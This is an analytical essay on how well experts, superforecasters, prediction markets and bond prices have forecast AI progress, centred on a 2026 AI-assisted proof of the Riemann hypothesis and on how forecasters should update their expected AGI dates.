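The Forecasting Research Institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys the same people repeatedly so researchers can follow how they change their minds. The panel has more than 330 computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

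*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, reported that the best model solved none of the hard problems without external tools. The median expert in the survey expected the best score on hard problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent, years earlier than the median forecast.

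The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is probably right, but the 14 per cent is a predicted score, not a probability. An expert could have thought 14 per cent the most likely score and still given a one in five chance to a score of 33 per cent or more. The result would then be very weak evidence against her forecast. To know how surprised the experts should have been, we would need the probabilities each of them gave to the full range of possible scores.

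Forecasters did better in a survey about 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, and on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. It was fairly close on two benchmarks for computer use and software repair. The exception was Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had reasoned from the benchmark's difficulty instead of extending the existing trend.

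These forecasts may have been better than those of 2022 because they covered only about the next year, or because people had seen how fast language models were improving. Either way, forecasters don't always underestimate AI results.

### The Riemann hypothesis

For most of the past decade, forecasts that AI was unlikely to solve a Millennium Prize Problem were correct. On the forecasting site Metaculus, clearthis and Caracoa asked in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* whether this would happen before July 2025. The 73 forecasters put the probability at 1 per cent. It did not happen, so their forecast received a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001.

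The forecasts for 2026 turned out worse. *Understanding AI* reports that superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. If the Riemann proof counts, that forecast gets the poor score of 0.81 calculated above, though the forecasters did take the possibility seriously.

Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis itself were further off. Just before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, was for a proof in 2035. As recently as July 2026, it had been for the 2040s. According to the newsletter, many users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

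The most quoted missed forecast is Terence Tao's. He spoke about the hypothesis in October, 35 days before the announcement, and news reports describe his forecast differently. thezvi quotes him as saying "maybe 2050". Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* says he suggested that people and AI might manage it *by* 2050, which a proof in 2026 would not contradict. The New Indian Express reports him as saying that a solution could not be expected *before* 2050, which would make him wrong. "Maybe 2050" seems to be a rough central guess, and Tao was clearly surprised by the timing. But he gave no probability, so nobody can score the forecast or tell how likely he thought an early proof was.

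Other mathematicians expected more from AI. In July, Jacob Tsimerman told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" become "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). He had just won a Fields Medal and was joining OpenAI's safety team. The Riemann proof fits his view better than it fits Tao's, but "very shortly" is at least as hard to score as "maybe 2050".

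A bet is a firmer forecast than a remark, but it may reveal little about how likely each side thought the result was. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet Daniel Litt, at even odds, that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and Schwartz has now won $200. The bet shows only that Schwartz thought a proof by then was more likely than not, and that Litt thought it less likely than not. Litt would have taken the bet whether he put the chance at 40 per cent or 1 per cent.

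AI systems made the same mistake as people. In an answer that thezvi reproduces, Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 per cent and called any figure above 0.5 per cent "badly miscalibrated". When the predicted event happens, a forecast of 0.05 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.999, not much worse than the 0.81 for a forecast of 10 per cent, which is 200 times as high. The logarithmic score, another common measure, penalises extreme confidence more. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is 2.3 for 10 per cent and 7.6 for 0.05 per cent.

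On 20 July a social media user called Myk described the Riemann hypothesis being solved on 21 November 2026, the day independent groups certified the proof. But Myk's post also described Gödel's theorems collapsing in February 2027. Thousands of people post about the future of AI, and one will sometimes name the right day by luck.

After the proof, some people may have overcorrected. Traders had given a 5 per cent chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem before 2028. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Within a week, the price rose above 50 per cent. By Bayes' rule, to move from 5 to 50 per cent, traders would have to think the week's news 19 times as likely if the problem will be settled before 2028 as if it won't. thezvi calls this an overreaction but also considers 5 per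 cent too low.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

The best-known early forecasts about AI erred in the other direction. In 1956 Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw built the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems of elementary logic. In their 1958 paper "Heuristic Problem Solving", based on a talk Simon gave in 1957, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They also expected computers to write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

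Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997, so chess took about four times as long as Simon and Newell had predicted. The date for the theorem depends on which theorems count as important. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. Someone who doesn't consider that theorem important might put the date as late as 2026, nearly sixty years after the deadline. Simon and Newell gave no probabilities, but their wording suggests great confidence, and they were badly wrong about the timing. They were right that machines would eventually do both things, which many of their critics doubted.

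*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a more recent example. It is a scenario that describes AI's progress almost month by month and includes many predictions that readers can check. When its authors graded the predictions for 2025, they found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they later put the figure at 75 per cent. A development that the scenario places a year after publication would take about 18 months at 65 per cent of that pace, or 16 months at 75 per cent.

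The authors assessed their own predictions and had to decide how to combine test scores with vaguer predictions, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But they publicly reported that they had been too optimistic, which few people who make forecasts about AI have done. The scenario was still a bold forecast, and progress can be slower than *AI 2027* predicted but much faster than the superforecasters of 2022 expected.

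### How the record can mislead

The choice of questions can make forecasters look too cautious. Researchers tend to write questions about a benchmark when AI has begun to improve on it or when they expect AI to improve. The best score so far also cannot fall, which limits how far a forecast can be too high. When the best model solved no hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a forecast of 14 per cent could be at most 14 points too high but up to 86 points too low. Even forecasters with no bias towards caution could therefore make their largest errors by guessing too low.

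Picking out forecasts after the results are known can also make either side look foolish. thezvi links to a list of failed predictions that AI would hit a wall or miss a milestone, which embarrasses sceptics. A list of AI researchers' promises since 1958 would embarrass enthusiasts just as much. The tournament and the panel are better evidence because their organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers.

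People may also disagree about whether the predicted event has happened. Understanding AI describes the superforecasters' 10 per cent as the chance of any solution to another Millennium problem, while the institute says its panel asked when AI would help to solve one. A human proof like the one Alessandro Masullo is attempting would count under the first version but not the second. If a question required official recognition from the Clay Institute, even the Riemann proof could not count in 2026, because Clay waits two years before recognising a solution.

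AI's role in a proof is harder to judge. Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?*, a question on a site where people trade on predictions, requires AI to be credited as "the principal solver" in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof might fail this test because Alpöge guided Claude. Traders on Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* faced the same difficulty when the price stood at 27 per cent. The deadline was also confusing, because the title gives the end of 2028 but a note gives a closing date a year earlier.

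isinlor (2020) avoided deadlines in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, a Metaculus question that stood at 38 per cent in a copy from November 2025. But someone still has to decide which problem was next. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes that OpenAI's September result concerned a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Institute's official description allows for such a force, though many people would think of the version without one as the real problem.

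Even a benchmark score can change after people have graded forecasts of it. Epoch AI revised the 2025 result for OSWorld, which tests how well AI operates a computer, from 66.3 to 72.6 per cent after publishing its analysis. Forecasters can reduce disputes over such changes by writing down which source will settle the question.

### Test results and real-world effects

People who correctly forecast a test result can still misjudge its practical effects. A record score needs only one success by the best system under the test's conditions. For the way people work to change, many organisations must buy the system, trust it and reorganise around it, and the law may hinder them. Someone who sees test scores rise faster than she expected may therefore expect practical changes sooner than they will come.

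In the 2022 tournament, forecasters underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated how cheap hydrogen would become and how much carbon dioxide machines would capture. This appears to fit the pattern, but the overestimates concerned other technologies, and energy projects may simply be slower than software. If so, the contrast is weak evidence of how AI's test scores relate to its practical effects. Within AI, the best-known overestimate of a practical effect is Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, which people remember partly because it failed so publicly.

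Since 2022, forecasters have underestimated what AI would achieve in mathematics and programming more often than they have overestimated it, and by larger margins. The 2025 survey and *AI 2027* are exceptions. People have plausibly overestimated AI's effects on work and the economy, but too few recorded forecasts with dates and probabilities to compare this error properly with the underestimates. Some better evidence is due in 2030, when the tournament's questions about labour force participation in rich countries and the share of American output from software and information services will be resolved.

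## From judging results to expecting dates

A forecaster who calls an AI result minor usually doesn't change her expected date for transformative AI. Doing this once has little effect, but doing it for every result can have a very large one, depending on how much the results have in common.

### Ten small updates

Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI could come either early, between 2030 and 2040, or late, between 2040 and 2100, with every year equally likely within each period. If she gives the early period a 20 per cent chance, her median date is 2062.

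AI then achieves ten things, each 1.3 times as likely if transformative AI is coming early as if it is coming late. By Bayes' rule, the first raises her probability of early arrival from 20 per cent to about 25 and moves her median date only two years earlier, so she might understandably not bother to update. But if the results are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to about 13.8 (1.3^10). Her odds rise from 0.25 to 3.4, her probability rises to 78 per cent, and her median date moves to 2036. A colleague who rounds each ratio down to 1 still expects 2062, although they disagreed only slightly about each result.

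"Independent" here means that, once we know whether transformative AI is coming early, learning of one result doesn't change how likely the next one is. This is rarely true of AI results. Many of the most impressive ones since 2025 are in mathematics and programming, where AI systems can use automatic checks to reject their failed attempts. If these checks explain all ten results, the results are much weaker evidence than ten separate surprises would be.

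To see how much weaker, suppose the forecaster thinks AI will become very good at checkable work with a probability of 90 per cent if transformative AI is early and 60 per cent if it is late. With this skill, AI has a 70 per cent chance of solving each problem on a list, and without it 20 per cent. The likelihood ratio of the first solution is then

(0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.65 / 0.50 = 1.3

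This is the same ratio as before. But after three solutions she is nearly certain that AI has the skill, so she learns almost nothing new from later ones. The combined ratio for all ten is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, and more solutions could not raise it.

| How she treats the ten results | Combined ratio | Chance of early arrival | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 1.3 each | 13.8 | 78% | 2036 |
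| Independent, but only 1.15 each | 4.0 | 50% | 2039 |
| Three groups, each with its own shared cause | 3.3 | 45% | 2045 |
| One shared cause | 1.5 | 27% | 2058 |
| Each rounded to 1 | 1 | 20% | 2062 |

If all ten results share one cause, the colleague who ignored them expects a date four years too late, while someone who multiplied the ratios expects one 22 years too early. If the results are independent, the colleague's date is 26 years too late. So which of them makes the larger mistake depends on how many separate causes the results have. A success in a field without automatic checks, such as treating patients, could therefore justify a larger update than another theorem, even if the theorem was harder.

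Failed attempts also count as evidence, and in the example each has a ratio of 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.7. If all the attempts were independent, seven failures would cancel nearly all the effect of ten successes, reducing the combined ratio from 13.8 to 1.1. Anyone who bases a date on the successes that companies announce has to guess how many failures the companies left out.

### Predictable updating

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) describes a related error in people's worries about AI. He noticed that each time a company released a model like GPT-4, many people who hadn't been worried that AI might destroy humanity became much more worried. He accepts that this makes sense if the model's abilities surprised them, or if they had other unexpected evidence, such as concerned experts quitting their jobs. It makes less sense if they could have seen the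 improvement coming. He argues that we should worry now as much as we expect to worry once we can see advanced machine intelligence up close.

By conservation of expected evidence, someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent can't consistently think there is more than a 4 per cent chance that she will later put it at 50 per cent, because 4 per cent of 50 per cent is already 2 per cent. If she thinks a few more impressive models would probably bring her to 50 per cent, she really believes the risk is higher than 2 per cent. The same reasoning applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Someone who gives AGI by 2040 a 10 per cent chance, but expects to say 40 per cent after a few more years of ordinary progress, should raise her estimate now.

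Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, gave similar advice about the Riemann hypothesis. In a December 2024 post reproduced on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, he told readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved it. He said that since they would predictably get that news one day, they could "go ahead and feel that way NOW". Mowshowitz agreed that week, but said people should keep some of the shock for when the date moved closer.

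When the proof came, Mowshowitz felt only "a small lurch" and mostly kept his views, because earlier advances in mathematics had already changed them. He had recorded his attitude two years before, so this is not just hindsight. But expecting AI to prove the hypothesis one day is different from expecting it in 2026, and he admits that the timing surprised him. Anyone who had expected the proof in 2035 should ask whether her other forecast dates are also too late, unless she has a reason to think the mistake was specific to mathematics.

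### Whether any result could serve as a fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, argued that there will be no clear sign that AGI is near, although some people say they will take AGI seriously once there is one. He started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke entered a room while students filled in a questionnaire. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

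Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back because they fear looking foolish. He argued that a fire alarm works mainly by letting everyone know that everyone else knows it is acceptable to leave. He expected AI progress to produce warning signs, but ones that are "always going to be arguable".

Yudkowsky's argument is partly historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. These examples show that an invention can be close even when its inventors think it is far away, and outsiders had little chance of judging better. But Yudkowsky chose them because they are striking, and he grants that people also said "fifty years" when it was true.

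He also defends some discounting of AI successes. We are unsure how hard tasks are for machines, and the first impressive tasks AI manages tend to be the ones whose difficulty we most overestimated. An early success is therefore partly evidence that the task was easy, as he thinks Deep Blue's win was for chess. But people can give this explanation after every success, so he expects them to keep arguing until AGI exists.

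Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80 or 90 per cent on a test of ambiguous pronouns, where the best result was then 50 to 60 per cent. Within months a program reached about 70 per cent. Yudkowsky took the hesitation to mean that the panel had no real model of progress behind its distant dates. This is one anecdote, told by someone with a strong view, but the question is a good one. One could also ask enthusiasts for the least impressive thing they are very confident AI *will* do within two years.

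Four years later, the researcher Katja Grace disputed the argument in *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021). She takes Yudkowsky to mean that no development will prove the danger clearly enough for people to express alarm without embarrassment. She replies that people came to take climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons seriously without any single development of that kind. Evidence accumulated, some people risked embarrassment by speaking up early, and others gradually joined them. She also points out that people often ignore real fire alarms, and that we could try to build better ones for AI.

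Later events support parts of both arguments. Yudkowsky expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep mocking such worries until the end. Instead, The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said in the summer of 2026 that the singularity, the point at which people can no longer keep up with AI's improvement of itself, had already arrived. Fear of looking foolish evidently doesn't stop executives from making such claims, though they also have a commercial motive for making them. Grace's account of gradual change fits this better. But Yudkowsky was right that the signs would remain disputed, as the reaction to the Riemann proof shows.

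### What the Riemann proof implies about other abilities

Yudkowsky treated the proof as a warning. In a statement quoted by thezvi, he called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of 15 per cent enriched uranium, which is not yet fit for weapons but comes from a process that could produce weapons-grade uranium. He expects the methods to work for anything people can test definitively, including making AI better at making AI.

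This is consistent with his 2017 essay, since he never denied that there would be strong evidence, only that everyone would accept it. Understanding AI traces part of the problem's fame to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which imagines an AI that converts the solar system into computing material to prove the hypothesis. But Bostrom uses the hypothesis as an example of a very hard task, and does not say that a proof would mean danger was near. Yudkowsky's December 2024 post is better evidence that the problem was "named in advance", at least by him.

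Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, also saw the proof as a sign that superintelligence is close. According to Omni's *AI-chefen*, he wrote that many physicists would agree that the atomic bomb was an easy homework problem compared with the Riemann hypothesis. But building the bomb took years of experiments, huge factories and scarce materials as well as hard thinking. A system that can find a proof would still need the experiments, factories and materials, which may be why success in mathematics might not carry over to projects like Wang's example.

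Another commentator quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, Dave Kasten, called the proof the archetypal thing one would expect to see in a "takeoff", a period when AI improves extremely fast. He may be right, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how likely such a proof would be if AI were very good at mathematics and only average at most other work. If it would be nearly as likely in that case, the proof is only weak evidence of a takeoff.

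Understanding AI takes that second possibility seriously, but adds that the skill resembles the mathematical optimisation used to improve AI models, so the proof might still be an early sign of faster progress. Yudkowsky's prediction also covers only things that can be tested. The two sides therefore disagree less about what the proof shows than about how much of AI research can be tested, and whether AI improved in that way would get better at everything else.

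Some AI research is easy to test. For example, a program can measure whether a new training method reaches the same score with less computing power. Choosing a worthwhile question and knowing when the evidence answers it are harder to check, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 failed at both. Success on such open-ended research would be much better evidence for Yudkowsky's view than solving another Millennium problem. If AI systems keep solving famous problems for several years without speeding up AI research, that would favour the narrower reading.

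### How the expected dates have moved

Forecasts of AGI have moved in both directions while results improved. They are hard to compare because each group asks about a different event.

The organisation AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the survey published in 2017, the researchers gave this an even chance of happening within 44 years, or by about 2060. The date for an even chance was still 2060 in the 2022 survey, then moved to 2047 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. A later survey put it at 2042.

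The wording of a survey question can change the dates researchers give more than years of news do. Yudkowsky notes that in the same 2017 survey, researchers who were asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply gave a date 121 years away. That was 77 years later than the answer about tasks, although the ability to do every task should include the ability to do every job. One reader of his essay suggested that the format caused much of the gap, because this group had first given dates for several particular occupations and may have felt obliged to give a later one for "all occupations". Either way, a survey's date is only a rough measure of what researchers believe, though a change in the answers to the same question is still informative.

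In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when an AI system would be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median year was 2050, assuming such a system arrives before 2100. They gave that an 80 per cent chance, so the implied chance of arrival by 2050 is only about 40 per cent.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expected AGI much earlier. His median date for AGI, roughly AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was 2028 when the scenario came out in April 2025 and around 2030 by that November. He was right to respond to new results with a later date, because AI was improving quickly but more slowly than he had predicted.

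| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2060, then 2047, then 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Kokotajlo | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028, then about 2030 (by late 2025) |
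| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes four tests, including a Turing test and an old video game | August 2028 (in July 2026) |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system passes a harder Turing test, does well on knowledge tests and has general robotic skills | October 2032 (in July 2026) |

The Metaculus date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, while AI systems were breaking records on one benchmark after another. This looks like discounting, but the question's definition could also explain it. A single system must pass a Turing test of a kind once used in a competition that no longer runs, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A system might be able to do all this long before anyone tests it.

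The other explanation is the passage of time. A comment under Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of someone who rolls a 20-sided die until she gets a 1. However many times she has already rolled, she expects to need 20 more rolls. In the same way, if forecasters think AGI is equally likely to arrive in any coming year, their median date will move a year later for every year it does not arrive. A slip of eleven months over those eleven months would mean they thought AGI was as far away as before, and a smaller slip would mean they thought it was closer.

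### What bond prices suggest

Investors also have views about transformative AI, and they lose money if those views are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, proposed inferring these views from real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer, and no reason if they expect it to kill them. Either way, lenders would demand more interest, so real rates should rise. Chow and colleagues took low rates to mean that investors did not expect either outcome within 30 years and firmly rejected dates within ten.

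*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how yields on US government bonds, the annual returns that buyers receive, changed around major AI model releases. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It tracks yields from several weeks before each release to several weeks after.

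Long-term yields *fell*, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they found that movements this extreme would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release. In a window of 30 days the figure was 13 per cent, so that result is less secure.

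They then divided the releases by whether the Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier or later around them. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, but showed no clear change around the 13 where it moved later. This suggests that investors respond to news about AI progress, at least when it looks like good news.

But Chow and colleagues' theory predicts that yields would rise if AGI seemed closer. In a simple economic model, the fall in yields would mean that an average release lowered expected growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations. AI may shift wealth towards people who save a lot and buy safe bonds, or improve the government's finances and so make its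 debt safer. Either change could lower yields even if investors expected faster growth.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, added open models (those anyone can download and run), which the original study had mostly left out. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around the 24 releases of closed models in his sample, as before, but rose by about as much around the 23 releases of open models. The average over all the releases was close to zero.

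Forecasts of AGI moved similarly around both kinds of release, and Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yields between releases that brought the Metaculus date forward and those that pushed it back. This weakens the case that the bond market was reacting to the expected date of AGI. Investors may instead care about who will profit from a model, or the release dates may have coincided with other news. Björkegren also calculated that, on the original study's first estimates, releases in 2023 and 2024 would have lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points, which is hard to believe when the average yield was only about 4.25%.

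The bond studies give some evidence that investors treat at least some model releases as important, but we can't yet translate their reaction into a date. The researchers also didn't ask investors how significant they thought each model was.

### Why a date may stay where it is

A person who sees a major AI result and doesn't change the date she forecasts for an event may be discounting the result. She may also define the event more strictly, or believe the pace of change depends on how quickly people put AI to use.

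Changing the definition of AGI can hide a change of mind. Someone who expected AGI by 2040 and now insists that it must include skilled physical work can keep her date however well AI does at mathematics. This is moving the goalposts unless she has a reason she would have accepted before. An enthusiast can instead loosen the definition once a product is ready. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day say AGI was created with the company's GPT-6 Astra model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Outside researchers replied that the model's record scores depended on heavy optimisation of its instructions. Gary Marcus complained in The Week that none of the executives who announce the singularity has defined it.

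Nick Bostrom gave a more useful reason for restraint in the same article. He sees the "first stirrings" of AI improving itself, but says today's systems cannot keep learning from experience, so using one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Anyone who gives this reason has said in advance that an AI able to keep learning from experience would change their mind.

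Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case for a late date that doesn't dismiss AI's achievements. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products and spreading those products through the economy. They think the last stage takes decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. For example, factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around them. In medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous, people also have good reasons to adopt AI cautiously.

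On this view, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be an extraordinary achievement and still be almost no evidence for or against transformative AI by 2035 (a likelihood ratio close to 1), because a lack of mathematical ability never held the economy back. Narayanan and Kapoor published their argument before most of these results, so they didn't invent it to explain them away. They also noted that passing a bar exam is little evidence of whether a system can do a lawyer's job. Being able to do the job is a standard that doesn't get harder each time AI passes another exam.

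Their argument is weaker if AI can speed up its own adoption. Companies had to rebuild their factories to use electric motors, but they might be able to give an AI system the same instructions and software they give a new remote employee. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that although about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. That figure is more than two years old, and if it rose rapidly and productivity clearly rose too, that would be evidence against their argument. Their argument is also no reason to expect AGI late if AGI means only that a system *can* do the work, whether or not anyone uses it.

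We can often tell the three explanations apart by asking a forecaster when AI will be able to do nearly all office work and when it will have transformed the economy. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor can move the first date much earlier after a series of strong results without changing the second. Someone who changes neither date must either think the results are weak evidence about office work, which she can defend with an argument about checkable tasks, or be discounting the results.

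Nobody seems to have shown directly that discounting causes people to expect transformative AI later. Surveys of dates rarely ask the same people how significant they found particular results, and the experiments on discounting did not ask for dates. Even if people who call results minor also gave later dates, their expectations about dates could be causing their judgements of the results. Someone with good reasons to be confident that AGI is far off should be more inclined to suspect that an impressive result came from a narrow method. Researchers could test whether discounting affects dates by showing a random half of a group of forecasters evidence that a new result was harder to achieve than it looked, then checking whether that half gave earlier dates than the others.
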